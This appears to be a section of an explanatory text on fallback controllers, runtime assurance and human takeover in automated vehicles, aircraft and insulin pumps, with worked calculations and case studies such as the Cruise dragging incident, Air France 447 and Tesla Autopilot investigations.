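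For braking in a straight line, one formula describes all recoverable states. Bends, slopes and other traffic often make these states too complicated to calculate in advance. In such cases, the decision module can simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it stays within the limits and ends somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that this method works better in changing surroundings, but that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors. The method also allows designers to use a backup planner that has not been proven safe. If the planner finds no safe manoeuvre at one check, the vehicle carries out the last manoeuvre that passed. This works only if the surroundings have changed no more than the earlier check allowed for.

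*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the quality of the switching depends on how accurately designers can describe the set of recoverable states. The backup takes over unnecessarily if they underestimate this set, and too late if they overestimate it. The paper notes that some designs use several fallback controllers to make the switching less cautious. A van that can steer around an obstacle as well as brake can recover from more states than one that can only brake.

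### Slowing down before visibility falls

In fog, the van's stopping distance must be no longer than its view. With a view of 60 m, the van can drive at 20 m/s, because it needs 50 m to stop. If the view falls to *s* metres, the highest safe speed is

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2as)

where *a* is the braking rate and *t* the delay. For a view of 40 m, this gives −2.5 + √(6.25 + 400), or about 17.7 m/s.

That is only 12% slower, but the van must already be driving at this speed when the view shrinks. If it is still at 20 m/s and an obstacle appears 40 m ahead, it travels 10 m during the delay, which leaves 30 m for braking. It reaches the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. Slowing from 20 to 17.7 m/s at the full braking rate takes about a second and 19 m of road, including the delay, so the van must start this at least 19 m before the denser fog. If it brakes at a gentle 1 m/s²,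 it must start 54 m before.

When the fog thickens gradually, the van can slow down as its view shrinks. At 20 m/s, each reduction of 1 m/s shortens the stopping distance by about 4.5 m. If the view shrinks by 9 m every second, the van has to brake at about 2 m/s² to keep up. Braking fully, it can keep up with a view that shrinks by up to *v* + *at* metres every second, which is 22.5 m at this speed. A fog bank with a sharp edge can reduce the view much faster than that, so the van needs advance warning, perhaps from other vehicles or a weather service.

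The decision module must likewise allow for the largest loss of visibility that could occur before its next check, as well as for the van's own motion. A state that was recoverable with 60 m of view may not be recoverable with 40 m, even if the van's speed hasn't changed and its controllers work perfectly.

### When both controllers use the same wrong estimate

The safety proof for the backup controller usually assumes that its input is correct. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a typical Simplex design in which the system sends all necessary sensor data to both the main and backup controllers. An error in that data can then affect both controllers and the decision module.

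Suppose the van's software overestimates the distance to the lorry by 15 m. When the estimate reaches 53 m, the decision module follows its rule and gives control to the backup, which brakes as its designers proved it would. But the lorry is only 38 m away. After the delay, the van has 28 m left for braking and hits the lorry at 11 m/s. If the software missed the lorry, the decision module would never switch to the backup. Similarly, a backup that relied on the same altitude estimate could not have saved HAKUTO-R Mission 1.

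Designers can require the backup to be able to recover from every state within the estimate's uncertainty. If the distance estimate can be wrong by 15 m, the van should switch at an estimated 68 m instead of 53 m. This causes more unnecessary interventions, and it works only if the stated uncertainty is right. An overconfident camera model would give the decision module too small a margin.

A backup with its own way of detecting obstacles offers better protection. *Perception Simplex* (2022) adds a safety layer that uses a simple, verifiable method to check whether an obstacle exists, without having to identify it. If the main software has missed an obstacle and a collision is possible, this layer takes over and abandons the trip. It calculates everywhere each obstacle could reach, given the obstacle's position, speed and maximum acceleration. For example, a standing pedestrian who can accelerate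 at 2 m/s² could move up to 1 m in one second and 4 m in two. The region grows quickly, so a backup that looks far ahead in time may brake for pedestrians who don't intend to cross.

Both methods can still fail from a common cause if they use the same lidar in the same spray. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces this risk. The backup can also share a computer with the primary controller. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), Simplex guarantees safety only if the backup and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. If the operating system crashes either of them, the guarantee no longer holds, however simple the controllers are.

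### Runtime assurance and ASTM F3269

Simplex is one form of *runtime assurance*, in which a separate mechanism checks a controller's commands during operation and changes unsafe ones. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which the primary controller was a person. A student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

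Auto GCAS predicts the path of this recovery manoeuvre and starts it when the path, with a safety buffer, would meet the terrain. The system must not start the manoeuvre too early, because pilots often fly low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that a recovery would not disturb pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

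Auto GCAS's developers ranked avoiding collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One reason is that a recovery based on bad data can cause a crash. If the inertial navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore does not activate when a subsystem it depends on has failed. An F-16 still has a conscious pilot flying it at that point, but a driverless van that disabled its backup whenever the backup's sensors failed would have nothing left to stop it.

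A switch to a backup can also be abrupt. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' commands with changing weights. But an equal blend of accelerating at 2 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s² is braking at only 1.5 m/s², so the blending has to start well before full braking becomes necessary. Another method is to calculate the smallest change that makes the primary controller's command safe:

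choose u to minimise (u − u_desired)², subject to the vehicle staying in a recoverable state

If the primary controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the highest safe value is 0.5 m/s², the safety filter reduces the command to 0.5 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues found in a simple simulation that such filters intervene more smoothly than a switch to a backup controller, but they generally need more computation.

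ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269, its standard on runtime assurance for aircraft, in 2017. The 2021 revision also allows mechanisms other than a switch. According to Hobbs and colleagues, F3269 was ASTM's first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. They present the Simplex approach as a near-term route to certifying aircraft whose main software can't be verified by existing methods.

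The architecture in F3269 can include several recovery functions, for example one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of forbidden airspace. These functions can conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace at the same time, a design that handles the most critical problem first may make the aircraft climb into the forbidden airspace. Engineers can combine the functions so that each takes account of the others, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this costs much more and takes longer. Separate functions are easier to verify individually, but engineers still have to prove that the decision module chooses correctly among them.

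### Airbus flight-control laws

Many systems can continue at reduced performance before they have to stop. Their designers define an ordered set of modes, each needing less information or equipment than the one above it. The Airbus A330 has such modes, which Airbus calls *laws*, in the flight-control computers that turn the pilots' inputs into movements of the control surfaces.

| Law | Example of a cause | What the pilots keep or lose |
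|---|---|---|
| Normal | No relevant fault | Limits on load, pitch, bank, speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Fault in one air-data reference | Load and bank limits remain, but stall protection may be lost |
| Alternate 2 | Faults in two air-data references | The load limit remains, but pitch and bank limits and stall protection are lost |
| Direct | Failure of all three inertial references | No protections, and the surfaces follow the sidestick directly |
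| Mechanical backup | Loss of electronic control | Pitch through the trim wheel, and direction through the rudder pedals |

The order follows from the information each function needs. Stall protection depends on air data, so the computers could do harm if they kept enforcing it with false readings. Direct law needs much less information, but the pilots have to do more.

The crew also has to understand which protections the aircraft has lost. Pulling the sidestick fully back does not stall the aircraft in normal law if its sensors are working, but it can in alternate law, as it did on Air France flight 447 in 2009. Switching to a lower law therefore makes the computers less dependent on bad data but demands more of the pilots, often while they are already dealing with a fault.

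A mode can also leave behind settings that make the next one harder to use. On XL Airways Germany flight 888T, the automatic trim moved the horizontal stabiliser to its full nose-up position as the aircraft slowed. During the stall, the computers changed to direct law, in which the pilots have to trim by hand. The BEA found that the crew did not do so, and the nose-up setting made it harder to regain control. Before the stall, the aircraft had remained in normal law because the two frozen vanes agreed, so the computers did not detect the fault that should have moved it to a lower mode.

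### Reduced modes in a platoon of cars

Road vehicles that drive close together need to reduce operation in steps, because the car behind may hit one that stops suddenly. In *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons*, Zarrouki, Klös and colleagues (2019) designed such steps for fully automated cars in a *platoon*, a line of vehicles that exchange data by radio. They based the design on a one-eighth-scale model car.

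In platoon mode, each car receives data from the platoon's leader and from the car directly ahead. If it loses the leader's data, it falls back to cooperative adaptive cruise control, which needs only the car ahead. If it also loses that link, it falls back to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which uses only its own sensors. Before it changes mode, the car looks for another source of the same information:

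| Information | Normal source | Fallback sources |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car ahead | Lidar and ultrasonic sensors together | Either sensor alone, then satellite positions with wheel data |
| Own motion | Wheel encoder | Inertial unit, then an estimate from the motor |
| Motion of the car ahead | Direct radio link | Messages forwarded by the leader, then distance measurements |
| Motion of the leader | Direct radio link | Messages forwarded by the car ahead |

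Fallback sources are slower or less accurate, so the car has to keep a larger gap:

gap = distance at standstill + reaction time × speed

Each fault adds a constant to the reaction time. Suppose the standstill distance is 2 m, the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, and the platoon drives at 25 m/s. The gap is 9.5 m. If a lidar failure adds 0.2 seconds, the gap must grow to 14.5 m. (These numbers are only illustrative, and developers would have to measure the delays for each car.)

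The car cannot open the larger gap instantly. If it drives 1 m/s slower than the car ahead, it takes five seconds to gain the extra 5 m. During that time it follows too closely for its remaining sensors. Braking harder shortens this period but reduces the gap to the car behind. The car could instead always keep a gap large enough for its next mode, but it would lose part of the benefit of driving in a platoon.

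A simple ladder of modes also does not cover every combination of faults. Zarrouki and colleagues describe the modes as a partial order, in which neither mode is better than the other for some pairs. The lidar, the ultrasonic sensors, the wheel encoder, the inertial unit and the two radio links can each work or fail, which gives 64 combinations. Some fallbacks also depend on each other. Each radio link can replace the other by forwarding messages, but the car loses both if its own radio fails.

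The team tested the mode changes in a software model and assumed that the car detects every fault. The design shows how to organise the responses, but not how well they would work if a fault went undetected on the road. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scheme for parcel-delivery vehicles that includes a remote operator. An onboard monitor checks that a zone around the vehicle is free of obstacles, and the operator can step in. Aniculaesei's team tested the scheme in a laboratory and on a test track, but it assumes a fast radio network with little delay.

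### Insulin delivery when glucose readings fail

Some systems must keep working when their main sensor fails. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all the time, and if their pump stops, acids can build up to dangerous levels in their blood within hours. In *automated insulin delivery*, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the pump. If the readings stop, the pump returns to preset doses.

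Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial system of this kind in the United States, delivers insulin at a fixed rate for up to 90 minutes when it lacks reliable readings. After that, it returns to the user's preset programme, which can vary the rate with the time of day.

How often people leave the automated mode depends strongly on the system and the user. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) tested a different system in 112 people, with 56 others as a comparison group. The typical user spent 90% of the time in the automated mode. *Six Months of Hybrid Closed Loop in the Real-World* (Berget, Messer and colleagues, 2020) followed 92 young users of the 670G, who spent about 66% of the time in the automated mode in the first month and 51% in the sixth. The 670G left the automated mode when readings were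 missing but also, for example, after long periods of high glucose, and users could switch the mode off.

In the trial by Brown and colleagues, users of the automated system increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%. The comparison group, who used a sensor and mostly pumps without this automation, stayed at 59%. If the fallback works as well as the comparison group's treatment, using it a tenth of the time would lower overall time in range by only about one percentage point.

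That estimate is probably too optimistic for a sensor failure. The comparison group had working sensors that could warn them of low glucose, but a user whose readings stop loses both the automation and the warning. Insulin also acts for several hours, so if the algorithm has just increased the dose, switching to the preset programme cannot remove the insulin already delivered. Neither study measured the effect of individual switches, so they show that the automation helps on average but not how dangerous a particular loss of readings is.

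Preset doses also protect only against missing readings. If the sensor keeps reporting a glucose level higher than the real one, the algorithm will deliver too much insulin, just as the van's backup braked too late because it used a wrong distance.

### Choosing a safe place to stop

Hobbs and colleagues note that a backup plan must end in a state the vehicle can maintain. A car or a vertical-takeoff drone can stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. A stationary car meets this condition in a model that contains only the car, but on a real road it can be hit from behind, block an ambulance or leave its passengers exposed to traffic.

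The best place to stop depends on the risk of getting there and the risk of waiting there:

total risk = risk of the manoeuvre + risk per minute × minutes of waiting

Suppose the van has to wait 20 minutes for help. If it stops in its lane, the risk of being hit is 1 in 10,000 per minute, or 1 in 500 overall. If it uses its remaining sensors to drive on to a shoulder, the risk is 1 in 5,000 for the drive and 1 in 100,000 per minute for the wait. The total is 1 in 2,500, a fifth of the risk of stopping in the lane. Stopping at once may be better in other cases, for example if the van cannot see whether the shoulder is clear, because the manoeuvre can then be riskier than staying in the lane.

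Most work on runtime assurance for driving does not address this comparison. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), this work mainly checks whether the vehicle avoids collisions, stays on the road and can carry out individual manoeuvres. A stop can pass all these checks and still leave the vehicle somewhere it cannot continue from.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

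On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but also hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. According to their findings, which Cruise published in January 2024, the taxi moved again because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to pull the taxi out of traffic after a side impact instead of keeping it where it was. It was no longer tracking the woman, although a camera on the side of the taxi still showed her legs. The taxi stopped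 for the second time only when it detected a mismatch in its wheel speeds, caused by a wheel spinning against her leg.

The pull-over was therefore designed for an event that had not happened. Pulling over after a minor side impact can be sensible, since a car that stays in its lane may be hit again. Here, the software treated the manoeuvre as low-risk when moving was the most dangerous thing the car could do. The car's backup behaviour relied on the same mistaken assessment of the situation as its normal driving.

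If the software stops tracking a pedestrian just before a collision, it should treat her as possibly under the car until it has evidence that she isn't. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stationary after this kind of collision.

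The companies under investigation paid for the report, but its technical findings are unfavourable to Cruise and consistent with the recall. The report also criticised Cruise's managers for failing to make clear to regulators that the taxi had dragged the woman.

A good rule would let a car move after a collision only if its sensors, or a person who can see the area, confirm that nobody is underneath or next to it. A stricter rule, that a car must never move after any contact, would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave cars stopped in fast traffic after a scratch. It would need exceptions too, for example for a car that had stopped on a railway crossing.

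### Waymo's cars in floodwater

A reduced mode can also be too weak for the hazard. Slowing down helps in fog, for example, but does not protect a car that then drives into deep water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and was swept away, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May. The recall described a software fault that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

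After the recall, Waymo's cars got stuck again in a sudden storm in Atlanta. A passenger who works for AJC said that her taxi tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park, where a Waymo employee had to reverse it out. The company did not explain the manoeuvre, so it is unclear why the software selected the car park. But if the software could not detect the flood, it could not determine whether the car park was safer than the road.

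Waymo had taken precautions against flooding as part of the recall, and it uses official weather alerts as one input. The company said that streets in Atlanta flooded before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory. The precautions were therefore least effective when flooding came before an official warning.

When a warning comes early, the company can stop the whole fleet before it encounters the hazard. Waymo did this in San Francisco on 23 November 2026, ahead of storms forecast to bring heavy rain and flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). A car already parked in a depot does not have to find a safe place to stop in rising water. Stopping the fleet early follows the same principle as slowing down before visibility falls, but passengers lose the service, sometimes for a storm that turns out to be mild.

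## Handing control to a driver, a pilot or remote staff

When the software can't continue and has no good place to stop, it often hands control to a person. People can handle situations that no designer foresaw, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. But a driver who has been reading starts with less information than a backup controller, which can copy the software's list of nearby vehicles.

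### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 30 m/s while its driver reads on a phone. Roadworks close the lane ahead, and the car issues a transition demand. The driver then has to go through five stages.

| Stage | What the driver has to do | What researchers can measure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hear, see or feel the alert | Time until the first glance up | The alert is only a small light |
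| Looking | Look at the road and the mirrors | Direction of gaze | The driver looks at the dashboard instead |
| Understanding | Work out why the car needs help and where other vehicles are | Very little directly | The driver misses a car in the next lane |
| Acting | Steer or brake | Wheel angle and pedal position | The driver brakes when only steering would help |
| Stabilising | Settle in a lane at a suitable speed | Lane position and steering corrections | The driver overcorrects and swerves |

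If noticing takes 0.5 seconds, looking 0.5, understanding 2, acting 0.5 and stabilising 3, the car travels 195 m before the driver has steady control. A driver who reaches for the wheel while looking up may be holding it after 1.5 seconds. At that moment, the handover still needs another five seconds and 150 m. (These times are only illustrative.)

Most studies stop timing the handover before its last stage. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some count it from when the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Others, including Liang and colleagues, count it from the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

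Two studies in the review found that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes from one situation to another. This may be because reaching for the wheel is partly a reflex. Detecting hands on the wheel alone therefore doesn't show whether the driver has understood a complicated situation. The first deliberate input is better evidence of understanding, but a 2-degree turn counts as a takeover even if the driver steers towards the hazard.

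### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These studies gave 520 average times between an alert or critical event and the driver's intervention. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The paper also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies.

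| Change in conditions | Effect on the average time |
|---|---|
| Longer instead of shorter time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the takeover | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
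| Alert with sound instead of a visual alert only | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Human reaction times in these situations are not fixed, because people respond more slowly when they have a longer *time budget*, the time available until the automation reaches its limit. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency.

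Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of the team, point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the average and that collisions are outliers among the takeover times. The spread of times grows with the average (correlation 0.82), so a condition that slows the typical driver usually delays the slowest ones even more. Martens and Zhang also note that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well.

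Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers without time pressure. The drivers read a newspaper or monitored the car until it prompted them to resume control. Those who read responded more slowly and less consistently, and take-over times were much longer than in earlier research, which had mostly studied urgent situations. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the drivers were 20 to 52 years old, the simulated speed was 70 mph (113 km/h), and the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A car at that speed travels about 800 m in 25.7 seconds.

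The result supports the researchers' advice, in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), to design for the whole range of takeover times and not just the average. It does not mean that every car must give 26 seconds' warning, because that driver would probably have responded faster to an urgent alarm.

Later work has confirmed that response times vary widely. In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to respond to an urgent situation in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. In another, older drivers who were reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to respond to a non-urgent situation, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for data with a long tail of high values, a time budget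 equal to that average would be too short for about four drivers in ten. One in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds, and one in 100 would need more than 10.3.

Most of these results come from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. If the people in these cars were mostly trained test drivers already watching the road, we can infer little from that average about how quickly someone who is reading would take over.

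Giving drivers more time to take over doesn't always help. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improve as the time budget rises above what a driver needs, but get worse again when it becomes unnecessarily long. One reason is that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Because drivers need different amounts of time, a fixed budget will be too short for some and too long for others.

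### UN Regulation 157

Rules for Level 3 cars have to specify what happens when the driver responds slowly or not at all. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorway-like roads. The original version covered speeds up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The amended version sets the following sequence.

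| Time after the transition demand starts | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Show a visual alert with sound or vibration, stop films and other entertainment on its own screens, and keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the alert and add vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Start a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded |
| During the manoeuvre | Switch on the hazard lights, aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and come to a standstill |
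| After stopping | Stay where it is until the driver moves it, and keep the system off until the next engine start |

After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once. It should stop in the place with the lowest achievable risk, which may be the hard shoulder. It may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. Even then, it may have to stop in its own lane.

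For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. At 130 km/h (36 m/s), it travels 361 m in the 10 seconds after the demand and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s², so it must issue the demand at least 524 m before the event. The car stops about 19 seconds after the demand. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took almost seven seconds longer than that to resume control.

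For an unplanned event, such as unexpected roadworks, the car tells the driver to take over when it detects the problem. If it detects a closed lane 200 m ahead, it will reach the closure in 5.5 seconds at its current speed, long before it is allowed to start a minimum risk manoeuvre. The regulation therefore requires the system to prevent that collision without relying on the driver. The system must be able to stop before it reaches a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, and it must carry out an emergency manoeuvre if a crash is imminent.

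The car also has to check beforehand whether the driver could take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and head movement, have shown otherwise in the last 30 seconds. It warns a driver it considers unavailable, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds without a suitable response, it issues a transition demand. The minimum risk manoeuvre cannot start until 10 seconds after that demand. If a driver falls asleep and the car uses the full 30 and 15 seconds, it therefore has to drive safely for about 55 seconds before the manoeuvre can start.

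Before a driver can end a transition demand by holding the wheel, the car must confirm that they are attentive, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road or into the mirrors. A driver can also take over by steering with enough force, and the force required depends partly on their attentiveness. These checks cover whether the driver notices, looks and acts, but a camera that tracks their eyes can't confirm that they have understood the situation.

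The regulation is still changing. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists several more sets of amendments since 2023, the latest from 19 January 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the separate UN regulation for automated driving systems.

### Air France flight 447

More time does not guarantee a successful takeover. The crew of Air France flight 447 had more than four minutes on 1 June 2009, far longer than any time budget for drivers. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

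According to the BEA's 2012 final report, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes used to measure the aircraft's airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the computers disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust control. They also switched from normal law to alternate law, in which the A330 no longer prevents a stall and is more sensitive to the pilot's roll commands. The monitor correctly detected bad data, but it passed control to the crew just as the airspeed readings, the control behaviour and the division of work all changed.

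The aircraft was flying level and needed only small corrections. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots hold a suitable pitch and thrust, which keeps the aircraft at a reasonable speed even if the instruments don't show it. The crew never started this procedure. The pilot who was flying took control at once and said so, but he pulled the nose up while he struggled to keep the wings level. The A330 climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It was entering a stall less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

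The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it, and the nose-up inputs continued. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still raised. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

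The icing had affected the airspeed readings for only about a minute. For most of the fall, the aircraft was working but the crew misunderstood what it was doing. This can happen through *mode confusion*, which means acting as if the automation were in one mode when it is in another. For example, a pilot who doesn't realise that the aircraft has left normal law may pull the sidestick fully back and expect the computers to prevent a stall.

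The BEA could not establish what the pilot believed, so mode confusion is only one possible explanation. The other co-pilot had read out the message that the aircraft was in alternate law, but the crew did not discuss what this meant. The pilot may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. The flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times and may have encouraged him to keep the nose up.

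The stall warning became misleading. The computers ignored the angle of attack when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots (111 km/h), because the designers did not expect a valid reading at such a low speed in flight. The warning therefore stopped when the stall became very deep. When the pilot pushed the nose down, the measured airspeed rose and the warning came back, which made the correct action seem to cause the problem.

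The pilots had also not trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. But the situation was survivable, as the BEA examined 13 other cases in which airspeed readings had failed in cruise, and none of those crews lost control. Designers should make the aircraft show its crew what still works and what to do next, as well as what has failed. Otherwise, a pilot faced with several alarms and a list of faults still has to work out that the right response is to hold the nose steady.

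### Tesla's Autopilot and driver attention

Pilots at least know they are responsible for monitoring the automation, and they train for it. Drivers of Level 2 cars have the same responsibility but no special training, and they may get no warning that they need to take over. Regulators have examined this problem most thoroughly in Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering.

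NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises investigation EA22002, which covered about two million cars. The agency examined 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated for another reason. It sorted the other 467 into three groups.

| Kind of crash | Number |
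|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, although an attentive driver would have had time to respond | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions, such as rain | 145 |

In its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes that apparently involved misuse Tesla could have foreseen. The agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving and was so easy to switch on. As a result, drivers trusted the system more than its abilities justified.

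A longer time budget can't solve the problem by itself. In the 211 frontal crashes, the drivers had enough time but apparently did not use it, much like the Uber operator in Tempe who looked at her phone. In the 111 crashes after an accidental switch-off, the car handed control to drivers who had not meant to take it. If a driver nudges the wheel and doesn't notice that the automatic steering has stopped, neither the driver nor the system is steering, and the car may drift off the road within seconds.

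Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings and reduce mode confusion. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another to check whether the recall had worked. The later case, EA26002, concerns a different weakness, in which alerts come too late or not at all when cameras have poor visibility.

The findings show that some drivers stop paying attention when a system works well most of the time, and that the checks in these cars often failed to prevent this. The crash counts alone can't show whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous overall. NHTSA would also need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on, and how often similar drivers crash without it on the same roads.

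### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

A driver who reacts quickly can still crash if the warning comes too late. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province, China. Three university students died. The car was using Xiaomi's Level 2 driving assistance. Three days later, the company published a timeline based on data the car had sent it.

| Time | Event |
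|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driving assistance starts, with the car at 116 km/h |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees to the left and presses the brake pedal 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The wheel is 1 degree to the right, and the brake pedal is at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier, with a last confirmed speed of 97 km/h |

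The driver took over about one second after the warning, and the impact followed one to three seconds later. This was a completed takeover under Liang and colleagues' definition, and it was much faster than the meta-analysis's average of 2.25 seconds for urgent situations. But the driver steered far to the left and then back to the right within about a second, which suggests that they were still looking for a way to avoid a crash when the car hit the barrier.

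Whether anyone could have stopped in time depends on how long after the warning the impact occurred. At 116 km/h, a car braking hard on a dry road, at 8 m/s², needs about 65 m to stop. If the impact came two seconds after the warning, the barrier was only about 60 m away when the warning was given, so even instant full braking would not have been enough. If it came four seconds after, the barrier was nearly 120 m away, and a driver who braked fully after one second could just have stopped.

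Xiaomi had an interest in how people interpreted this timeline, which doesn't show where the driver was looking. A driver in a Level 2 car must watch the road, so in principle they should have seen the roadworks before the alert. But when a car travelling at 116 km/h at night detects a closed lane only a few seconds before reaching it, a driver who is distracted, reacts slowly or responds wrongly at first has almost no time to recover.

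### The San Francisco blackout

Driverless cars have no driver to alert, so they send questions to remote staff. This reduces the time pressure, because a car can stop while it waits for an answer. But many cars may need help at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that it affected up to 130,000 customers, and that videos showed several Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the failure also knocked out cellular networks, and Waymo operates about 1,000 taxis in the city.

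Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A car sometimes requests confirmation from a person before it crosses. With so many signals dark at once, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups.

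Each car was working roughly as Waymo had designed it, and asking for confirmation was a reasonable precaution for a single car. Waymo had introduced the checks when its fleet was smaller, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. It later changed the software to give cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark traffic signals more decisively and ask for confirmation less often.

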